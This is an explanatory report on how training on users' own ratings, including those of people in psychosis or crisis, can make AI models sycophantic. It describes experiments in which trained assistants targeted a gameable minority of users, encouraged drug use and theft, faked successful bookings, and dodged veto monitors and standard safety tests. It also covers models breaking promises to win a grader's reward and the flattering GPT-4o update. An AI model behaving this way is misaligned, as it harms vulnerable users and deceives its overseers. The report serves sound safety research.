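# Why feedback from users in crisis or holding delusions can push assistant training toward harm

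## How users' ratings train an assistant, and why more ratings from vulnerable users may not help

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behavior from people's opinions of their answers. A user presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or picks the better of two answers, and the company can use these ratings to train later versions to give the kind of answer people approved of. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on people tending to approve of answers that are good for them, which they do much of the time.

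The assumption is shakier for a vulnerable user, someone whose current state, such as psychosis, mania, compulsive anxiety or a suicidal crisis, makes a harmful answer more likely or more damaging. Someone convinced that the neighbors have bugged his flat may approve of an assistant that helps him hunt for the microphones and mark down one that asks how he has been sleeping. The first assistant gives a validating answer, which affirms the user's belief, fear or plan. The second gives a grounding answer, which takes the distress seriously without affirming the false belief or harmful plan. If people reliably reward validation throughout an episode, the period such a state lasts, then a company that gathers more of their ratings trains its model more strongly toward the wrong answers. The problem is related to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users at the expense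 of the truth or the users' own interests.

### From a rating to a behavior

Training starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, so that it replies like an assistant. Ratings usually come in after that. The model writes two or more answers to the same conversation, and a rater marks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a preference model, also called a reward model: a second model that reads a conversation and a candidate answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

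P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them, rA − rB. With a gap of 0, the preference model predicts an even split among raters. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% choose A, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Fitting means adjusting the model until its predictions best match the raters' choices. If 70% of raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, whatever their reasons for picking it. A thumbs-up on a single answer involves no comparison, so to use it, developers can train a model to predict how likely an answer is to get one and treat that probability as a reward.

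In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result, in which training multiplies the starting odds of answer A against answer B by exp(gap/λ), where gap is the difference between their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, a gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70–30 split of opinion, moves two equally likely answers to odds of about 69 to 1, so the assistant gives the preferred answer almost every time. Real training only approximates this result, but it generally amplifies preferences in the same way, so a modest tilt in the ratings can have a large effect on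 the assistant's behavior.

### Whose ratings, and what else goes in

Many of the ratings in this process come from paid annotators, who follow instructions and usually judge other people's conversations. Users rate their own conversations, when they feel like it and by whatever standard they like. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture, without testing it, that training yields more sycophantic rewards when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who holds a misconception will favor the answer that repeats it. They also cite earlier evidence that outside raters lean toward answers that match the user's views, even when truthfulness is held constant.

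Companies treat annotators' comparisons and users' reactions differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains its AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward. Separate models predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, send a "love" reaction, or carry on chatting within ten minutes. The team found these user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It used only two, the thumbs-up and the continued chat, to help select examples for fine-tuning, and left their use in reinforcement learning as an open question. OpenAI went further in April 2025 by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in a ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains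 on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

Human ratings of either kind are now used alongside written principles and feedback from other models. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that humans were the only reliable source of feedback data until models improved. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", a long statement of the values it wants its model Claude to have. Claude uses the document to generate training conversations and to rank possible responses. Anthropic still uses crowd workers too, and its September 2026 technical report on the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among their tasks. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, judge that human feedback remains central and add that most preference data capture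 what people want in the short term.

A user's thumbs-up is one of several inputs to training, and a company can adjust its weight. That weight should depend on what the thumbs-up measures.

### The case for hearing from vulnerable users

There is a good argument for collecting more ratings from vulnerable users, because a group that is absent from the data cannot shape the model, and nobody can safely infer its wishes from everyone else's. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the replies, but fewer than a quarter of the respondents asked for any other single value. They also disagreed about features such as humanlike behavior and strict guardrails, which some wanted and others rejected outright. Even a group that is in the data may have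 little influence on the model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators liking direct answers and 40% liking careful caveats. A model that optimizes for the average learns to be direct, which suits the 40% badly.

Both points apply fairly strongly to people with serious mental illness. These people may notice faults that a healthy annotator would miss, such as a scripted hotline message that seems dismissive, or a reply that treats every mention of a diagnosis as an emergency. If a company excluded them, it would be deciding what helps them without asking them.

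A group's ratings can fail in two ways. They may be missing, so the model learns too little about what the group wants. Or they may be plentiful and sincere but misleading, because they conflict with the group's interests. Collecting more ratings fixes only the first problem. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call better sampling "a relatively straightforward problem to solve" compared with the harder questions of what the training should aim at and whether a comparison alone can express that aim.

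Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should ask whether ratings measure preferences before asking how to combine them. When they excluded the most inconsistent annotators from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their tests are designed to detect people who have no settled view. Someone in a delusional episode may have an extremely settled view and could pass consistency checks on different days. Misleading ratings from such users can reflect genuine preferences, which makes them harder to catch than noise.

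### A worked example

Suppose that in conversations about a frightening belief, the assistant can give a grounding answer, G, or a validating answer, V, and that G is better for the person. In this invented example, users in an episode prefer G 10% of the time, and other raters prefer it 70% of the time. At first, the preference model cannot tell the two groups apart, so it fits one reward gap to the pooled ratings. If users in an episode supply a share s of the ratings, the pooled preference for G is 0.7 − 0.6s, and the fitted gap is the log-odds of that preference. The last column assumes that the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before training and that λ is 0.2.

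| Share of ratings from users in an episode | Pooled preference for G | Reward gap, rG − rV | How often the trained assistant gives G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.4% | 0.82 | 98% |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 | 83% |
| one third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

At 1% these users are badly under-represented, yet they get the better answer almost every time because everyone else's ratings outweigh theirs. Each step toward fuller representation makes the assistant worse for them and for everyone else who brings up such a belief, and past one third the reward favors V. Even an enormous sample would give the same result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging removes the effect of a rater's state only when such effects scatter around a stable preference. If the effects persistently favor one direction, they remain no matter how many ratings are collected.

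Even a small share of ratings from users in an episode can be harmful, because a preference model reads the conversation as well as the answer. Meta's model took in the character's instructions and the chat history, and a history in which someone has described secret messages from the television for an hour is not hard to tell from one about tax returns. If the model can recognize the episode from context, it fits a gap of 0.85 for most users and a separate gap of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, for users in an episode, whether they supply half of all ratings or one in a hundred.

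More data now only makes the estimate of the gap more precise. With 100 ratings from such conversations, the 95% margin of error puts the gap between about −2.85 and −1.54. With 10,000, which is only 1% of a million ratings, it lies between −2.26 and −2.13. At the same λ, a gap of −2.20 gives odds of roughly 59,000 to 1 in favor of V. No real training run reaches that ideal, but the assistant would learn to ground most people and validate precisely those whom validation harms. In the experiment described in the next section, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, and the model learned to single them out.

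Most real cases would fall between these extremes. Some of the conversations that the model treats as a delusional episode will come from novelists and worried relatives. The one-third threshold then applies within that cluster of conversations, not to the whole dataset. If 60% of the cluster's ratings come from users in an episode, pooled preference for G is 34% and the gap is −0.66, however small the cluster is.

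Shapira and colleagues tested whether real preference models contain gaps like these, using factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When they then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Because trivia questions are very different from conversations involving psychosis, these results support the mechanism but leave the size of any clinical effect unknown. The bias also persists in their mathematical analysis, which assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of ratings cannot be its cause.

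The example depends on whether people in a given state prefer the better answer more than half the time, which is an empirical question. If the invented figure had been 60% instead of 10%, the reward would have favored G whatever these people's share of the ratings, and extra ratings would have correctly reinforced that preference. There is no reason to expect the same figure for mania as for compulsive anxiety, or for every person with either. Ratings alone cannot settle the question, because the judgment that G is better has to come from another source.

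### A person and a state

The argument for representation is about which people give ratings, but each rating records a judgment made at a particular time, and the same person may judge differently when well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk account for this by letting the reward in the formula depend on the rater's state as well as on the answer. They were writing about paid annotators worn down by hours of disturbing material, but the same formula applies to users. They present the effect as a hypothesis to audit, without direct evidence that it has occurred.

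Suppose a person spends one month of the year in an episode and rates answers at a steady pace all year. Only about 8% of their ratings come from the episode, but these include nearly all their ratings of conversations about the bugged flat, the one context where the difference between G and V matters. The other eleven months contribute ratings of recipes and cover letters. A dataset can therefore include all of this person's ratings and still contain nothing about how they think, when well, an assistant should have answered them when ill. Finding out requires asking them again after recovery, and a thumbs button provides no way to do that.

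### Discounting, overriding and refusing

A developer who suspects that some ratings mislead can do several things about it, and arguments about paternalism tend to run them together.

Discounting a rating means giving it less weight in training, or none. Meta did this when it gave users' reactions a smaller role than annotators' comparisons, though its reason was noise rather than harm. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding or down-weighting ratings that reflect no real preference. In the pooled version of the example, even a partial discount helps. If users in an episode supply half the ratings and each of theirs counts for a quarter as much, the gap rises from −0.41 to 0.32. Once the model recognizes the episode, partial discounts do very little, because every rating in that context shrinks by the same factor. The proportions stay at 10 to 90, so the best-fitting gap stays at −2.20.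 Only a weight of zero removes that gap, and the preference model must then extrapolate from other conversations.

Overriding a rating goes further than discounting it, because the developer trains the model toward the answer that the user rated lower. Overriding requires a judgment that G is better, from a clinician or a written principle, for example, whereas discounting requires only doubt about the rating. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that marks the boundary between discounting and overriding. They subtract from the reward a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough that training doesn't make agreement more common. In the example, a penalty of 2.20 on V cancels the users' influence on the choice between the two answers. Any larger penalty would override their ratings by pushing the assistant toward G.

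When an assistant refuses a request, the user sees the refusal and can argue with it or go elsewhere. Discounting a user's rating changes nothing in the conversation where they gave it, but later affects how a new version of the model answers everyone. Either can happen without the other. A company can count a rating in full even though the assistant refused the request, and it can throw out a thumbs-up from a conversation in which the user got everything they wanted.

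## An experiment in which 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful answers

In the worked example, ratings from users in an episode did the most harm when the training process could separate those users from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model learns to make this distinction. They had other language models play the users, and called a user "gameable" if harmful answers could win its approval. When 2% of the users were gameable, the trained assistant encouraged those users in habits such as gambling, theft and drug use, and gave everyone else sensible advice. This experiment was the first controlled demonstration of such targeting. Later experiments support some of its findings and complicate others.

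### Training on one thumb at a time

Because a thumbs-up involves no comparison between answers, Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, a method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It needs no pairs and no preference model, and adjusts the assistant directly from single answers labeled good or bad. Each labeled answer has a value:

good answer: value = σ(β(r − z))

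bad answer: value = σ(β(z − r))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under the model being trained than under a reference copy, and z estimates how far the model's answers in general have drifted from that copy. The constant β sets how quickly the value levels off, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the model to raise these values. A crude change that makes a praised answer more likely but also disturbs the model's other answers raises z along with r, so the value increases little. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn exactly what made the answer good.

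Williams and colleagues ran KTO in rounds, as a company might if it kept retraining on new ratings. In each round, the current model held 160 conversations per environment, each from a different starting point. A second language model read each conversation and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team gave the ten highest-rated conversations a thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated a thumbs-down, and discarded the other 140. The model trained once on the labeled conversations, and the updated version started the next round. The team continued until ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably choose that one. An earlier set-up, which fine-tuned the model on only the highest-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably.

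### The simulated users

The therapy conversations are the closest to this report's subject. Each began with a profile written as if the app had kept notes on the person: name, age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. Then came a message about one of twelve problems, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these openings, about 77,000 for therapy and 128,000 for the whole study. The team asked it to give gameable users a trait implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and to give the others a trait implying independence.

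The simulated raters also got different instructions. In conversations about overspending, the prompt described a gameable user as someone who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and other users as wanting the chatbot to tell them not to. In both versions, the user hated scripted replies and refusals to engage. The assistant received the profile and the message but not the rater's instructions, so it had to learn from the ratings which users liked which responses.

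One simulated user, a pharmacist, was addicted to scratch cards and thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on managing the inventory so that nobody would notice.

The team built three other environments. In one, the assistant tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event through a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to invent successful bookings, keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or question whether the user wanted to go.

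In the advice conversations, simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling. Another model estimated whether they would go ahead. Those who did reported a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the political conversations, simulated users of four ideologies wanted the assistant to agree with them, and it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

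In the first runs, every user was gameable. The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. Because of its safety training, it initially gave almost no harmful answers outside some advice conversations. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the team had tuned those runs less thoroughly.

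### Why 2% was enough

Many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth, so making every simulated user gameable is unrealistic. The team therefore mixed gameable and non-gameable users. The share of gameable users made almost no difference to how the model treated them. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model still encouraged their harmful plans while behaving well with the other 98%.

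Some invented ratings show why. Suppose a gameable user rates a validating answer 8 and a grounding answer 4, and everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that grounds everyone averages 7.92, and one that validates everyone averages 4.08. A model that validates only the gameable users averages 8. That is only 0.08 points better on average than grounding everyone, but the whole gain comes from conversations with gameable users, where it is 4 points per conversation. The other 98% of users still get grounding answers, so they have no reason to lower their ratings.

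Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that default KTO favors the answer most people prefer when they disagree about two answers to the same prompt, but in this experiment the profiles made the prompts different. In their blog post of the same title, Williams and colleagues argue that the absolute number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. They point out that a model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris.

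A profile that describes someone as gullible is a very generous clue, and the team tried weaker ones:

- They removed the profile and left the model only the user's message. When the message made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned to target faster than it had with the profile. When the type was hard to tell, the model struggled with one-turn conversations but managed with two.
- They gave both kinds of user identical openings, so that only the later conversation could reveal the difference. The model gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with others.
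- They made favorite color the only difference, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful.

The color result is the most striking because it means an assistant can target users without understanding vulnerability. Any detail that correlates with how users rate answers is enough.

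These variations used an even mix of users, but the share of gameable users matters again when the signs are unclear. With the invented ratings above, validation gets a higher expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. At a 50% share, any sign that is more common among gameable users than among others is enough. At 2%, the sign has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users. A sign that appeared in 75% of gameable users and 20% of others would raise the chance from 2% to only about 7%, so the grounding answer would still get the higher expected rating. The team mentions this dependence on the base rate but did not test weak signs at 2%. Its main result therefore applies most directly to people whose state is obvious from what they write or from what the assistant remembers about them, such as someone who has spent an hour describing secret messages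 from the television. It may apply less directly to someone who is quietly becoming manic.

Targeting also depends on the user and the rater being the same person. When a paid annotator rates a stranger's conversation, the text reveals nothing about the annotator's character, so the model can learn only what pleases annotators on average.

### Why standard tests missed it

A developer would normally run safety tests before releasing a model like this. Williams and colleagues ran three public tests. In the first, the model answers quiz questions, with and without a hint of what the user believes. In the second, it comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, sometimes after being told that the user likes it or wrote it. In the third, it completes unfinished sentences, and the score is how often it does so with toxic language.

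Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same on the test as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The quiz questions don't include a profile of a dependent person who wants permission to gamble, so they don't trigger the behavior. The team compares what the model learned to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, although in this case it emerged from training without anyone planting it.

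A reader of the blog post suggested that adding the trigger to the tests might expose the harmful behavior. One of the researchers replied that the scores would probably look much worse, but the developer would have to know which trigger to add. The team recommends inspecting conversations of the kind used in training. Other language models could spot most of the harmful therapy and political answers in those conversations, but they did worse on the bookings and the advice, where the manipulation was less blatant.

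### Safety data and vetoes

The team first tried to fix this by mixing examples of safe behavior from two public collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behavior fell only slightly in some environments and hardly changed in therapy. The model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests still improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the fix had worked.

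The second remedy targeted the misleading ratings. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the conversations selected for training and vetoed bad ones, however the user had rated them. The team tried four main variants. The first used a short prompt to check whether the assistant's behavior was harmful, the second used a long list of principles covering matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice, and the third scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. These three ignored the user's rating of a vetoed conversation. The fourth used the short prompt again but turned vetoed conversations into thumbs-down examples, even when the user had given a thumbs-up.

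Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly the best. A fifth variant used both the harm score and the thumbs-down examples, but it did not combine their benefits. The vetoes failed in two ways.

In the therapy and political conversations, the vetoes caught most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them. By the end of the therapy runs, the veto model was rejecting nearly everything the assistant wrote. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation: among the conversations that passed, slightly more encouraging answers still got better ratings, and the model continued in that direction well beyond anything in its training data. The cutoff of 2 was already about as strict as was reasonable, since it roughly matched the level of harm the untrained model caused in therapy.

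For vulnerable users, this may be the most important finding in the study. A man who believes that his neighbors have bugged his flat may rate "That sounds frightening, and I can see why you'd check" above "That sounds frightening. Have you been sleeping?" The first answer is harmless, and no reviewer would veto it. But if thousands of such ratings favor the more validating answer, a model could learn to validate users' beliefs more strongly than any answer the reviewer approved. Besides removing every harmful example, a developer would then have to check whether the harmless ones tend to reward validation.

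In the booking and advice conversations, the veto model missed some of the harm. It caught the assistant lying about bookings, and the lying stopped. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the destination, so that the failed tool never came up. The team had told the veto model that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception, but the model still let these conversations through. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking when they had no ticket, but they might never have realized that the assistant had put them off the trip.

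The same vetoes worked better as a filter on the assistant's finished answers, at least in therapy and politics, where they blocked most of the harm. A company could run such a filter before sending each reply to a user. But the model would still have learned the harmful behavior, so the filter would have to catch it every time.

### Harm presented as help

The researchers also tested how the model would explain its advice. They took a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users, gave it a private scratchpad to use before answering, and told it to keep asking itself why it had chosen its goals. Its training had not included written reasoning.

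In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote in its scratchpad that the goal was to help him feel better and keep his job, then told him to take the drug. When the profile described him as open to other ways of handling stress, the same model praised him for staying off the drug for three days and suggested exercise or meditation.

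Nearly all the harmful answers came with reasons that appealed to the user's wellbeing. To rule out such reasons, the team then wrote a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, and in one scratchpad it dismissed the doctors as wrong. Openly sinister reasons, such as keeping control over the user, were rare. Williams and colleagues call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct justifications for what they already want to do.

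The researchers are cautious about interpreting the scratchpads, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. They also had to use an extreme prompt to get more than vague statements. Still, anyone who had checked the scratchpads for bad intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

### What the simulation takes for granted

The gameable users rewarded encouragement because they were instructed to. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such ratings, but cannot show how often real people give them. None of the twelve therapy topics involved delusions, mania or suicidal crisis.

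Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers. They find this plausible because people like to hear that they are right, rate before the consequences arrive, can't see everything a chatbot does, and in a few cases want to cause trouble. The reply is reasonable, because if 2% is enough, it hardly matters how realistically the experiment simulates the average user. But it doesn't establish which conditions produce these ratings, and a company would need to know that before deciding whose ratings to distrust.

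The researchers did not repeat the experiment with real people because it would have been expensive and, for these topics, ethically doubtful. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human annotators' feedback taught models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. They also concede that some of their settings are artificial, since real booking tools don't fail every time and risky choices don't reliably turn out well. They aimed to show that the behavior can emerge, without estimating how often it does.

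The researchers expected the training method to matter little because the ratings caused the manipulation. They thought better methods would make the manipulation more effective.

### Later experiments

That last expectation has only partly held up. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rebuilt the therapy, advice and political environments and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. Half of their simulated users were gameable.

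Targeting appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. In therapy conversations, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In advice and political conversations they exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues attributed the contrast between therapy and advice to differences in the prompts. The therapy prompt cast the model as a therapist and stated the user's vulnerability, whereas the advice prompt set up a general chatbot that had to infer from the user's writing how much they wanted validation. Larger models seemed to take more care when told that someone was vulnerable, but they were also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. Ordinary chatbot use is closer to the advice setting, since few users state their vulnerabilities at the start.

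The protection in therapy came from safety training rather than size itself. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became roughly as exploitative as the smallest chat models. The training method probably mattered too. GRPO can reinforce only what a model already tends to write in reply to a given prompt, and a well-trained model seldom writes anything terrible. The 2024 experiment selected the ten best-rated conversations out of 160, so one rare harmful answer could enter the training data if its user rated it highly. A more hopeful result from the new experiment was that simulated users in therapy and advice gave better ratings to answers that asked them questions, so a model can please such users without endorsing their plans. But the raters were again simulated, and the new experiment used an even mix of users, so it did not test the 2% result.

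Much newer models can exploit a weakness that a user mentions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales target, such as getting an airline customer to accept a voucher worth less than the refund. Twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to pursue the target. One of the newest, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost never pushed the hidden goal. Because the manipulation came from an instruction and not from training on ratings, the study shows that the ability is common but not that such training would bring it out.

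In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to please whoever grades them, even where no earlier rating has taught them what to do. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and other copies on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Then they gave the models a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

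A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would earn reward.

Williams and colleagues' model needed examples of gameable users to learn how to treat them. A model that can work out what its grader rewards might not need such examples. If it had learned that users' approval was the reward, it could infer from a conversation that a user wanted validation, and provide it. Nobody has shown this with vulnerable users, and the o3 experiments involved automated graders and coding. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about graders in such tasks but fall back on simpler habits in ordinary chat.

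Like OpenAI, Meta has used real users' reactions as a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model partly on the "Love" reactions that people gave to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on these reactions received 28% more of them. Optimizing too hard for them produced repetitive goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

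The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a Love reaction. Han and colleagues tried filtering these cases out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they kept the cases in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect. Both versions trained on Love reactions still scored somewhat lower for safety than the version trained without them.

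## GPT-4o, from the flattering update of April 2025 to the protests at its retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI had relied on what it calls its primary reward signal to keep ChatGPT from becoming sycophantic, just as Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect of Love reactions. Once the new reward was added, the primary signal was no longer strong enough. OpenAI changed several other things at the same time, so the cause is hard to establish.

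### Enthusiastic emails

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was helping to explain the mysteries of the universe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into them, and the company came to see them as a warning.

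The people who sent these emails would presumably have given the same conversations a thumbs-up, which would have looked like success in a count of ratings. Their emails alarmed OpenAI because they explained what they were praising. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

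### Four days in April

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and chose a handful that scored high for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

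Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise. OpenAI described the warning more mildly in its post-mortem, writing that some expert testers found the behavior "slightly off" and others were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had not listed sycophancy among the things to check by hand, and no test before release measured it. The company sided with the users over the testers and later called this "the wrong call".

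OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, such as validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

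The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, but the update had just added a reward for thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn more of them should do well on such a test even if its answers have not improved.

It is less obvious why the testers liked HH when OpenAI's most vocal users hated it within hours. The two groups may have had different tastes, or flattery may be pleasant in a single answer but tiresome after a weekend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published within days of the rollback, favored something like the second explanation, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

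### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI believes its combined changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. This can happen even if that signal stays the same, because training optimizes the weighted total of all the rewards.

Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while a reward based on users' thumbs scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs supply a share w of the total, the gap in favor of the candid answer is:

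gap = 0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w

Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example (λ of 0.2 and two answers that start out equally likely), a model trained on the primary reward alone gives the candid answer 82% of the time. That falls to 67% when the thumbs supply a fifth of the total reward, and to just under half when they supply two-fifths, because their contribution then offsets the primary reward's 0.3 advantage for candor.

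By the same arithmetic, several changes can each pass a test and still fail together. If three changes each take 0.12 off the original gap of 0.3, any one alone leaves the candid answer at 71%, but all three together bring it down to 43%. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself.

### Two accounts of the cause

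In its post-mortem, OpenAI said the update had combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH reached a simpler conclusion, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

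Both accounts can be true, since an overweighted reward may have been the largest of several causes. Neither includes a comparison with a version of the model trained the same way but without the thumbs reward, which would settle the matter.

The Times also reports details that the post-mortem omits or barely mentions. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success inside OpenAI. The reporting shows the company using return visits to choose between finished versions, not as a reward in training. Still, choosing a version that brings more people back selects for whatever brings them back, which could include dependence.

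Removing the April changes did not fix the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG as the default because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

Researchers had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. These comparisons might help explain why the March version was already sycophantic, but nobody has shown that they do.

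### Were vulnerable users' ratings to blame?

No published evidence establishes that ratings from vulnerable users in particular caused the change. A mild preference among users in general for answers that agree with them would have been enough. If 55% of all raters prefer a flattering answer, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.2, and under the earlier assumptions the trained assistant flatters 73% of the time.

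The way the update failed also suggests a general cause, because HH flattered even people who asked about cereal. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model that learned from a gameable minority still treated everyone else sensibly.

Users in an obvious episode were probably too few to shift the pooled ratings. After GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Even if those users rated answers 20 times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 1.4% of all ratings. They could still have changed how GPT-4o responded in conversations like their own, as the 2% did in the simulation, but no public evidence shows whether they did. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because by some estimates 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

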